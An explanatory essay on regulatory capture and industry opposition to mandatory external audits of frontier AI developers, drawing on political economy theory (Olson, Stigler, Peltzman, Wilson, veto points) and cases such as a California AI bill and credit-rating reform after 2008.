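# Regulatory capture and organised opposition to external audits of AI developers

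## What are regulatory capture and an external audit?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. In an external audit, a party outside a company checks the company's conduct or claims against a stated standard and reports the result. The two subjects meet in a recent California bill on the most capable AI models, which once required independent audits from 2030. By September 2025, legislators had removed the requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the legislature's analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

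The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. US laws and bills identify them by computing power and often by revenue. The Californian bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and put heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Several of these companies publish a safety framework, their own account of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone can read these documents, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether a company's staff follow them.

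### The principal and agent problem

Economists study the outsider's position as a principal and agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), who must judge the agent's conduct while seeing less of it. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed this problem for company managers and outside shareholders. They reasoned that if both sides look after themselves, the agent will sometimes act against the principal's interests. They defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on watching the agent (monitoring costs), what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding costs), and the loss that remains in spite of both (the residual loss).

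Their model explains why a company might ask for an audit when no law requires one. Suppose a founder who owns all of a firm sells 40 per cent of it. Each dollar of the firm's money that he then spends on his own comfort costs him only 60 cents, so he spends more freely, and the value of the firm drops from V* to V′. Buyers who foresee this will pay only 0.4V′ for their share. The founder ends up with 0.4V′ in cash and a holding worth 0.6V′, a total of V′, so he bears the whole loss of V* − V′. He therefore does better to promise at the outset that an accountant will audit the books, provided that the audit restores more value than he loses in fees and forgone comforts. In the model, the founder bears the cost of the audit through the share price, whichever side pays the accountant.

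All of this depends on buyers who can mark the price down. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that an AI model made possible may have bought nothing from its developer, and they have no contract with it. The public is thus a principal in a looser sense than Jensen and Meckling's. It lives with the developer's decisions and has to judge them, usually through a legislature or a regulator.

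Developers face some market pressure to undergo audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect business customers, government buyers, insurers and investors to favour developers that pass a rigorous audit. They also describe an opposing pressure, because careful developers pay for precautions while less careful ones can make similar claims at lower expense. As long as buyers cannot tell the two apart, voluntary audits will probably fall short of what the public would want, which is one reason legislatures consider whether to require them.

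An audit narrows the gap between what the company knows and what the principal knows. The auditor examines records that the company has good reason to keep private, and reports a conclusion without disclosing them. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and require an expert to interpret.

But the audit also adds another agent, the auditor, who acts for people who cannot watch the auditor at work. The same is true of a regulator or a legislator. Jensen and Meckling noted that this problem occurs in government bodies as well as in firms.

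### How an audit differs from other checks

Audits, licences, inspections, tests and reports differ in who does the checking and in what happens after a bad result, but debates about AI rules often treat them as stronger and weaker versions of the same thing.

| Check | Who checks | Against what standard | Who usually pays | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | A party outside the company | A law, an industry norm or the company's own framework | The auditee (the company under audit) | An adverse report, on which a regulator, court, customer or insurer may act |
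| Licence | A public authority, or a professional board with powers from the state | Conditions that an applicant must meet before starting | The applicant through fees, often with public money | The applicant may not start, or must stop |
| Government inspection | State officials | Legal rules already in force | Taxpayers, sometimes with a levy on the industry | Orders to put things right, fines or closure |
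| Model evaluation | The developer, a contractor or a government institute | Often none beyond a measurement; sometimes a danger threshold | The developer, a government or a charity | Nothing automatic; the developer may fix the fault or delay release |
| Self-reporting | The company itself, unless an authority follows up | Rules on what to disclose and when | The company | A penalty for a missing or false report |

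A company that needs a licence must wait for the authority's approval. A company under audit normally keeps operating, and a damning report does not stop it unless someone with power over the company acts on the findings. An inspector has that power or works for a body that does. A private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute provides, and the company often chooses the auditor. Legislators can combine these instruments, for example by making a clean audit a condition of a licence.

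In AI, people most often confuse an audit with a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. But testing a model cannot show how well the company guards it against theft, who overruled whom before a release, or whether the company is running a more dangerous system internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole organisation. They use "evaluation" more broadly than the table does, for any measurement of a model or of the company behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. They define a frontier AI audit as including both and relying on deep access to non-public information.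 Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from audit rules, which is a reason to be careful with its case for demand but hardly affects its definitions.

The Californian bill kept self-reporting. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. A compliance audit goes further, because an outsider checks whether the developer follows its own framework. But it doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with an undemanding one could pass easily.

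### What counts as regulatory capture

An industry that dislikes an outside check can try to influence several groups of people, and commentators tend to call all of this "capture". It can win over the agency that enforces a law, so that the statute stays the same but officials enforce it leniently. They may do so because they hope for a job in the industry, fear a fight with it, or have come to see things as it does after years of contact.

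Blocking a law differs from regulatory capture because opponents target legislators, and if they succeed, no agency receives a duty to enforce the law. Opponents who only partly succeed may dilute the law, which means it passes with amendments that weaken it.

Once a law requires audits, a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one without having to persuade any officials. Brundage and colleagues propose protections including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry.

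These operations leave different kinds of evidence. With a captured agency, a historian can compare the statute with the enforcement record. A blocked law leaves drafts, letters and lobbying records. A captured auditor produces reports that find no problems, and the first sign of trouble may be an accident that the auditor should have foreseen.

How much evidence should a claim of capture need? Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that critics make the charge far too readily, and they set a test with three parts:

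1. State what the public interest requires, definitely enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and acted on that intention, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept more than one measure of the public interest. A critic may use the repeated choices of democratic majorities or an economist's calculation of costs and benefits, but must defend the choice. They do not accept benefit alone or motive alone as proof of capture. Almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so someone almost always benefits. George Stigler, the economist behind the best-known theory of capture, nonetheless held that one should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects.

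Scholars have also long treated motive as proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome, not what the commission later did.

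The evidence is weaker for another standard example of regulatory capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the decision to existing stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that Moss and a colleague, Jonathan Decker, found essentially no evidence in the historical record that the stations had applied improper pressure. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

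Carpenter and Moss admit that their test will miss some real capture, because intent is hard to document. The test is also hard to apply to a bill that fails, since policy has not changed and a critic has to show that the bill would have passed without the industry's efforts. An amended bill is easier to assess because the earlier text supplies a baseline. In the Californian case, the committee's words show that legislators changed the text to meet opponents' objections, but not whether the public lost anything as a result. Carpenter and Moss are also slower to see capture when elected legislators make a decision than when a regulator quietly backs down, because voters have some say over the legislators.

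Older theories of capture focused on established firms that got the state to add rules, such as limits on who may enter a trade, to keep rivals out and prices up. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which organised firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. Corrosive capture can work through weak enforcement or through preemption, where a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. Carpenter and Moss think it is probably much more common than entry-barrier capture today, though they offer no count. A campaign to remove an audit requirement would be corrosive capture if it met the test for capture. Entry-barrier capture is also possible, since large developers might welcome an audit rule if only they could afford to comply.

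Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express as an inequality. Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above the level at which the rule is worth having, where B is the rule's benefits, K is its costs and C is what capture takes away. It is strong when C is large enough to bring the total below that level, and only then would the public do better to scrap the rule or start again. Based on case studies mostly of American agencies, they suspect that strong capture is rare. Someone who argues against mandatory audits because companies will capture the auditors therefore needs to show that the capture would be strong, not just that some would occur.

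Opposition to a rule does not prove capture either, since the opponent may be right. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues on principle against nearly all statutes written for a particular technology. He argues that legislators have to guess where the technology is going, and that rules are slow to change when they guess wrong. He also treats capture as a reason to pass fewer laws, because the largest companies are the best organised and will shape the rules to suit themselves. In his view, the general law of fraud, contract and liability for harm already covers most of what people fear from AI.

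Dickinson's article concerns technology law in general, and its case is weaker against audits than against detailed design rules. Someone could share his faith in general law and still want audits, because liability mostly applies after harm occurs, and a court must still decide whether the company took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit could document such care in advance, for businesses that adopt AI systems as well as for developers.

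Opponents with money at stake can still have a point. Trade associations objected that the Californian bill's revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, and they could cite the governor's own expert group in support. A regulator that relies on industry for technical information may look captured when nobody else has that information. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, concede that audits need meaningful standards, cost more as they go deeper, and could become box-ticking. Opponents' alternative proposals can help show their motives, because a company whose real objection is to a badly drafted audit clause can propose a better one.

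## Why can a small group defeat a rule that most people want?

Opponents of a rule have to organise before they can press their objections, good or bad, and some groups organise much more easily than others. Olson (1965) explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to promote it, even if all of them are rational and agree on what they want. Many economists and political scientists of his time had assumed that groups would promote their common interests much as a person promotes his own.

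A political victory is usually a collective good, which means that everyone in the group benefits, including people who did nothing to bring it about. For example, people breathe cleaner air whether or not they gave money to the campaign for it. Each member therefore does best by leaving the work to others, and in a large group the work often doesn't get done.

### Who has reason to hire a lobbyist?

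In an invented example, a proposed safety rule would cost five firms $20 million each and give 100 million people benefits worth $10 each. The total cost is $100 million and the total benefit is $1 billion, so society gains $900 million. Suppose also that each dollar of lobbying, on either side, moves the rule's chance of passing by 0.00001 percentage points. A $2 million campaign then moves it by 20 percentage points.

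A firm that spends $2 million against the rule cuts its expected loss by $4 million, so it profits even if the other four firms pay nothing. A $2 million campaign for the rule would bring citizens $200 million in expected benefits overall. But a citizen who gives one dollar to that campaign raises her own expected benefit by only a millionth of a dollar, so no citizen has a financial reason to contribute.

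A member gains by paying for a campaign alone if s × V × ΔP > C, where V is what the whole group has at stake, s is the member's share of it, ΔP is the change in probability the campaign causes, and C is the campaign's cost. The citizens' V is ten times the firms', but each citizen's s is one hundred-millionth, while each firm's is one fifth.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to provide the collective good alone, as each firm would here. If the same campaign cost $6 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but the five could split the bill at $1.2 million each and still gain far more than they paid. Olson called this an "intermediate" group, which may or may not organise, but whose members can see who has not paid. The 100 million citizens are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices whether any one person contributes. It is also much harder for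 them to find one another and agree on what to do.

Latent groups can organise if they use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. Olson thought the American Medical Association owed its political power largely to services such as medical journals and help with malpractice suits, which gave doctors a private reason to join. A campaign for safer products has fewer private benefits to offer each supporter.

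His evidence was mostly a count of who had organised. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of lobbies that reported to Congress in the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures fit the theory, but they don't show how often the lobbies got what they wanted.

Olson also thought that particular industries had disproportionate power over questions of special importance to them, but that business as a whole did not, because it is a large latent group. People who cite him often leave out this limit. Under his theory, a handful of AI developers would have an advantage in a dispute over auditing them, but not necessarily in a dispute that divides the whole economy.

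### How politicians weigh producers against voters

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), went further than Olson and argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products and fix prices. In return, the industry can offer a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money and help organising supporters.

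Voters could punish the party, but few have reason to find out what happened. Learning about an oil import quota takes time, and one informed vote will hardly change an election. Stigler added that a legislator who refuses oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards can't build a career on the public's gratitude. Each person is only slightly better off and most won't notice, but every industry he refuses will work hard to replace him.

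Stigler tested the idea on American weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them, where railways carried goods over longer distances (and so competed less with lorries), and where the roads were better. For four-wheeled lorries, these three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits between states.

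Stigler's test on occupational licensing was less successful. He examined whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger or more concentrated in cities, since both should have given it more political power. Across 11 occupations, nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He said the results were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article.

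One fact that his theory could not explain was that regulators made electricity companies charge customers the same rate whether they lived beside the grid or 500 miles from it. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives this example in its account of how Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, came to revise the theory in 1976. In Peltzman's model, a politician who sets a regulated price wants support from both producers and consumers. Write that support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. A higher price loses votes and a higher profit wins industry backing, so the politician raises the price until

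M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p.

The left side is the support the politician gains from the industry by raising the price slightly, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so dπ/dp is zero there. A small further rise would bring the industry nothing and would still annoy consumers. The politician therefore stops short of the monopoly price, and the industry gets only part of what it wants.

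If the same reasoning holds for an audit rule, legislators will often look for a compromise, and weakened rules will be more common than one would expect from counting lobbyists. The analogy is imperfect because a price can change by a cent, whereas even a modest audit has a substantial fixed cost.

Fixed costs can also divide an industry. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises later remarks in which Peltzman observed that rules with real benefits for health or safety may still favour large companies. Established drug companies can more easily bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective than small innovators can, and many small banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

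### Where an audit rule fits in Wilson's table

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, thought economists used capture to explain too much. In the late 1970s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies and test the theory. In the resulting book, published in 1980, he distinguished four kinds of politics by who bears a policy's costs and who receives its benefits.

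| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics, such as a dispute between railways and lorry firms | Client politics, such as a tax loophole for one industry |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as a limit on pollution from factories | Majoritarian politics, such as a state pension funded by a general payroll tax |

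A rule that makes frontier developers pay for external audits imposes costs on a few companies and protects a very large number of people, so it is an example of entrepreneurial politics. It usually needs a political entrepreneur, such as a legislator or campaigner, who takes up the cause of unorganised people in the hope of gaining votes, reputation or satisfaction.

The classification can change with the details. Auditing firms would gain business from a mandate, and if they lobbied for it, the dispute would look more like interest-group politics. If taxpayers paid the auditors, developers would have one less reason to object, though they would still bear the costs of disclosure and delay. The teaching text *Assessing the Lay of the Land* criticises Wilson's axes because politicians can change who bears the costs. The distribution of costs is therefore partly a result of politics and cannot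 fully explain it. The text instead sorts disputes by whether each side has organised effectively.

Wilson's table also sorts changes in policy, as Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, so repealing a rule can belong in a different cell from passing it. Repealing an audit requirement would give a few developers a large benefit and spread the increased risk across the public. This is client politics, the kind most favourable to an industry. The table does not reliably predict who will win, though, and *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* warns against treating it as a predictive theory.

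### How lobbyists gain influence without bribes

Researchers have repeatedly found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly a trade of money for votes, they should concentrate on undecided legislators instead. Hall and Deardorff (2006) set out to explain this pattern in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They also noted that the sums involved were small enough for an individual to afford. One careful study of contributions from American farm groups implied that an extra $180 bought a vote on the 1985 farm bill and $130 bought one in 1990.

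Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying works as a subsidy. Legislators care about many issues but have little time and few staff. Lobbyists give allied legislators research, draft text and information about other legislators' plans, so those allies can accomplish more of what they already wanted.

Suppose, for instance, that a legislator who dislikes an audit bill can spare 40 hours of staff time to work against it. If an industry lobbyist matches each hour with an hour of expert help, the total rises to 80 hours of work on amendments and arguments, without the lobbyist bribing her or changing her mind. She could move ten staff hours to a housing bill and still have 60 hours of work done against the audit bill, compared with 40 on her own.

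On this theory, lobbying is less sinister but harder to control. A limit on campaign donations would not stop a company from giving an allied legislator a well-drafted amendment. Advocacy groups can offer the same help, which explains why legislators give time to organisations that have no campaign money to give. But a group that can pay for more lawyers and analysts can subsidise more work. Because the subsidy goes to existing allies, it matters most at veto points, where a few committed legislators can hold up a bill.

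Technical knowledge gives an industry another advantage. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), the political scientist Nolan McCarty argued that when a subject is complex and the government has few experts, regulators have to learn from the companies they regulate. Those companies have reason to present the facts selectively, and regulators without independent knowledge cannot easily correct for this. Legislators may then have to choose between a rule that favours the industry and no rule.

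Too much information can have a similar effect. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, used the term "information capture" in 2010 for cases in which participants flood an agency with so much technical material that others can't keep up. American agencies must consider the comments they receive, and courts may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Companies therefore have an incentive to submit a great deal, while a small charity may lack the staff to read it all. Limiting submissions is a difficult solution because some of the material will be correct and useful.

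These advantages are greatest on subjects that voters ignore. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organised managers usually won when the public paid little attention. Politicians then had little to gain from learning the subject and tended to defer to business expertise. That expertise and private access to officials counted for less when the press and voters took an interest, because politicians had to answer to more people.

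Audit rules seem likely to get little public attention much of the time. A bill about dangerous AI may make headlines, but few people will follow a consultation on what records an auditor may see. Companies can therefore get much of what they want in the later stages of rule-making, even after losing the public debate over the bill.

### How often organised interests get their way

The largest study of American lobbying only partly supports the idea that the side with more money wins. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, identified the groups on each side of 98 issues and followed the issues for up to four years. The issues were ones that a sample of lobbyists had recently worked on, so they included obscure ones as well as famous ones. About 60 per cent of the campaigns for change failed. Differences in resources accounted for less than 5 per cent of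 the difference between success and failure.

Defenders of the status quo have a striking advantage. Supporters of a new policy have to get it onto a crowded agenda and then through every stage of the process, whereas opponents only need to block it at one. An industry that opposes a new audit rule starts with this advantage, however much it spends.

The weak effect of resources is harder to interpret. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so neither side had much more money than the other. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories by wealthy groups, which now only have to defend it. A sample of issues that lobbyists were working on will also miss proposals that people never made because they expected to lose.

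American tariff suspensions, which let companies import certain materials without paying duty, provide more specific evidence on opposition. Domestic producers of the same materials can object. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) examined suspension bills from 1999 to 2006 and the lobbying expenditures of the companies involved. Holding those expenditures constant, they found that a suspension was significantly less likely to pass when more competing firms opposed it. They took this to mean that legislators learned from the objections who would be harmed. If so, some successful opposition is an efficient way for legislators to learn about costs. But legislators hear only from those who speak up, and Olson's theory explains why the people who would benefit from a rule often stay silent.

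Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used a single statistical model to compare the influence of people on middle incomes, affluent people and major interest groups on 1,779 policy issues. Each issue was a proposed change that a national survey had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and they checked whether the federal government adopted it within four years. Affluent people and organised business had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. The status quo was also powerful, since changes with support from 80 per cent of the public passed only about 43 per cent of the time.

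Critics, including Bashir (2015), have disputed what follows from these results. Affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the issues, and that the affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those. This small advantage casts doubt on the claim that ordinary people have almost no influence. It has less bearing on the findings about organised groups, whose positions Gilens and Page measured separately.

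In *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder raised a different objection by asking why companies gave so little to campaigns if contributions could buy policies worth billions. They reviewed nearly 40 earlier studies of legislators' votes. In about three quarters of the results, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. They concluded that donors mostly give as a form of political participation, much as people give to causes they like.

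This is strong evidence against a simple market in votes, but Olson's argument doesn't depend on one. Hall and Deardorff noted that interest groups spent more on lobbying Congress than on campaign contributions and independent election spending combined. A company might also influence legislators by threatening to fund an opponent, without having to spend the money if the threat works. Such threats would be hard to detect in any study of donations, which is a reason for caution about the null results but not evidence of hidden influence.

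### When organised interests lose

An industry loses its organisational advantage if another organised group has a large stake on the other side. Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, apparently because farmers would have paid the higher fees and were a well-defined group that could resist. Business customers or insurers could similarly oppose AI developers in a dispute over audits if they expected to bear losses that an audit might prevent.

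Someone may also pay for the public's side without expecting a financial return. Olson acknowledged that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups. In the invented example, a donor who cared enough about safety could fund the entire $2 million campaign, and the 100 million beneficiaries would not have to organise. Political entrepreneurs can similarly contribute their time and reputation. This support may be fragile because it depends on a few people who can lose interest or move on.

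Disagreement within the industry further weakens its influence. A company that already meets a standard may welcome a rule that imposes costs on its rivals, and legislators who hear conflicting technical advice from two companies depend less on either. Independent experts in government also reduce that dependence, if they can get the information they need.

Public attention can overcome even a united industry. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* notes that politicians may serve an unorganised public if they expect voters to become angry and to trace the harm to them. A visible disaster makes both more likely. But public attention tends to fade sooner than an industry's interest in the details, so reformers are most likely to get a strong rule if they settle the important terms while people are still paying attention.

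Once a rule is in force, the status quo favours its supporters, because the industry has to win a majority to repeal it. This protects the text of the law better than its enforcement.

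## Where can an audit or licensing rule be stopped, and how?

An audit requirement can fail long before the first audit, and opponents can disable it years after it becomes law. A stage at which someone can stop a rule is called a veto point. Immergut (1990) used the idea in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* to explain why doctors blocked health reforms in some countries but not in others.

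### Veto points and veto players

Immergut compared health policy in Switzerland, France and Sweden. In 1929 all three governments did little more than subsidise voluntary health insurance. Politicians in each country later proposed compulsory insurance and controls on doctors' fees, and leading private doctors objected. By 1970 Switzerland had enacted neither reform, France had enacted both, and Sweden had enacted both and put all hospital doctors on salaries.

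Immergut attributed the difference to whether opponents could overturn the government's decision at a later stage. The strength of the medical profession does not explain it. Swedish doctors lost the most, even though they were the scarcest of the three groups, which should have helped them bargain, and over 90 per cent of them belonged to a single association.

In Switzerland, opponents of a law could call a referendum. After the Second World War, one chamber of parliament unanimously approved compulsory insurance for people on low incomes, and only three members of the other chamber voted against it. The medical association, employers, farmers and small businesses campaigned against the law, and voters rejected it in 1949. The unions, churches and sickness funds that supported it had far more members than its opponents, but people who expected to bear a law's costs were more likely to vote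 than people who expected to benefit.

The French case is the most informative because the constitution changed while the doctors' aims stayed much the same. Under the Fourth Republic, governments depended on unstable coalitions. Doctors sat in several of the parties those coalitions needed, and no party dared to introduce a bill on fees. The 1958 constitution let the government legislate by decree, and within two years of taking office, de Gaulle's government had imposed fee controls and salaried hospital work. Majorities in both chambers backed alternative proposals, but the government ignored them. The doctors lost in court, and their strike collapsed within months.

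Swedish governments usually had secure majorities, so doctors had nowhere to appeal. But in 1948 the government dropped a plan for a national health service when the opposition made it an election issue. Veto points can therefore appear and disappear as the political situation changes. Popic (2021) reached a related conclusion from health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, where the opposition's ability to use veto points depended on how stable the party system was.

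Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, focused on the actors rather than the stages. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. A country's constitution creates some, such as the US House, Senate and president. Others are parties in a governing coalition.

Suppose audit rules run from 0 (no audit) to 10 (the strictest), and each veto player prefers whichever rule is closer to its favourite. Current law is at 0, the House wants 8, the president wants 5 and the Senate wants 3. The Senate will accept anything between 0 and 6, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The House and the president would accept any of those rules too. Tsebelis calls the outcomes that can replace current law its winset, which here is everything between 0 and 6.

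Who makes the proposal also matters. If the House can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would propose a rule just below 6, whereas the Senate would propose 3 if it had that power. If opponents persuade the Senate to want only 1, nothing stricter than 2 can pass, even though the House and the president want the same as before. If the Senate comes to prefer no audit at all, nothing can pass.

Tsebelis takes no position on whether many veto players are a good thing, since they protect good laws as well as bad ones.

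### The arithmetic of six stages

Suppose an audit bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, get the governor's signature and survive a court challenge. If it has an 80 per cent chance at each of these six stages, and the stages are independent, its overall chance is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so it will probably fail even though it is likely to get through any single stage. At 90 per cent per stage, its overall chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

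The stages are not really independent, because opponents choose where to spend their effort and gain most at the weakest stage. If a bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five stages and a 50 per cent chance of passing a sixth, its overall chance is about 30 per cent. Taking 20 percentage points off the weak stage lowers that to 18 per cent, while the same cut at a strong stage lowers it only to 23 per cent.

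Other connections between stages help the bill. A bill that passes one committee has shown it has support, and its sponsor can trade a concession there for votes later. In the extreme case, where the same considerations decide every stage, a bill that survives one stage will survive them all, so its chance of passing is 80 per cent rather than 26. Sponsors can also reintroduce a bill that fails. With an independent 26 per cent chance in each of four sessions, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of passing at least once.

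The calculation illustrates why blocking a bill is easier than passing one, but it can't predict whether a particular bill will pass. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined a similar model by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, which made the success of any federal programme look paradoxical. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities it used and concluded that the result depended on the model's assumptions.

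### Eight ways to stop or weaken a rule

Opponents can act against a rule at any point from before anyone drafts it until after audits begin. The table lists eight moves, roughly in the order they become available, with the usual cost and visibility of each.

| Move | What it costs the opponent | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule off the agenda | Little: a few meetings, or a believable threat | Almost invisible, with no vote and often no draft |
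| Replace it with a study | Little at first, then the work of influencing the study | Public, but it can look like diligence |
| Dilute it | Lawyers' time and allies who will offer amendments | Visible to anyone who compares drafts |
| Delay its start | Little, though the opponent must use the time it gains | Public, but easy to overlook |
| Preempt it | A great deal: a majority at a higher level of government | High, unless it is part of a larger bill |
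| Cut the enforcer's budget | Influence over a few budget writers, often every year | Low, because the rule itself stays the same |
| Sue | Legal fees, perhaps for years, and the risk of a bad precedent | High, with public filings and a reasoned judgment |
| Shape the standard or the choice of auditor | Expert staff for years of technical meetings | Low outside the profession |

Opponents can sometimes keep a proposal off the agenda without doing anything. After failed attempts at reform, the Swiss social insurance office announced in 1961 that its next bill would leave out compulsory insurance and limits on doctors' fees. According to Immergut, the office wanted a bill that nobody would challenge in a referendum. The doctors then used the threat of a referendum to win the right to charge richer patients more.

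Studies are harder to judge, because legislators sometimes do need more information. *Moody's, S&P get a study break* (Barr, 2010) reported that the US Senate's version of the 2010 financial reforms called for at least two dozen studies. Jane D'Arista, an economics researcher, told Barr that studying a proposed limit on banks' derivatives trading was "a way to kill it without seeming to have shed blood". Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought Congress clearly didn't understand derivatives and could benefit from a report.

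A rule's supporters can also use dilution and delay. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, examined ten pieces of environmental legislation and described how phasing in a rule, or coupling it with other legislation, can spread its costs and benefits and so affect its chance of adoption. A late start may therefore be necessary to get a rule passed, but it also gives opponents years to repeal the rule before anyone has seen it work.

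Preemption can remove many local rules at once, which is why some opponents of state AI laws have sought it from Congress. A budget cut leaves the law in place but reduces the number of officials who can enforce it. Even a lawsuit that eventually fails can delay a rule if a court suspends the rule in the meantime. The French doctors got no such delay, because the government's decrees stayed in force.

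Opponents can still make a rule ineffective once audits are compulsory. They can press for a standard that almost every company already meets, or for letting companies choose their own auditors, a recurring issue in the reform of company audits.

### Credit-rating agencies after 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The issuer of a security typically pays for its rating, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* explains. An issuer that can also choose the agency can look for a generous one, much as a company can look for a lenient auditor. Three agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, dominate the industry, with 91 per cent of its revenue (Congressional Research Service, 2024). After the financial crisis, the U.S. Congress found that ratings of structured products, such as securities built from many mortgages, had been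 inaccurate and harmed the world economy.

Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to stop letting issuers choose the agency that first rated their structured products. A board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, would assign the agency instead. The Senate approved the amendment in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35, with 11 Republicans in favour (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 146*). Christopher Dodd, chairman of the banking committee that had drafted the underlying bill, opposed it, the Retirement Income Journal reported.

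The House had passed a different bill, so negotiators from both chambers had to agree on one text. In June the House Democrats proposed a study in place of the board. The first version of the compromise required no action after the study, according to the Star Tribune. The final version, in the U.S. Code (2010), gave the SEC 24 months to study the problem. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using Franken's design unless it judged that another would serve the public better. Franken said the compromise meant that "definite action will be taken".

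SEC staff finished the study in December 2012, five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, they compared an assignment system with two alternatives and recommended only a meeting at which supporters and critics could discuss them. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) states on its title page that the Commission itself had expressed no view. The meeting took place in May 2013, but the SEC did not create an assignment system afterwards.

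The rating agencies had a motive to derail the amendment, and the Center for Public Integrity credited their lobbyists with doing so. It calculated that the three largest agencies had spent more than $4 million on lobbying since 2009, mostly on financial reform. International Business Times' *Rating agencies dodge bullet in Wall St reform bill* reported that Moody's shares rose 6.6 per cent on the day of the compromise. The rise shows that investors expected the company to benefit, but not that the agencies brought the compromise about.

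The amendment might well have failed anyway. Dodd had opposed it from the start, and House negotiators said they needed more information. The Treasury official who led the administration's work on the reforms later told Financial Advisor that they had stopped short of proposals to give the government a dominant role in the market. The agencies also seem to have had other priorities. Former employees told the Center for Public Integrity that they feared lawsuits much more than Franken's board. In March 2010, a lobbyist for S&P's parent company wrote to two Republican senators asking them to oppose a change in liability.

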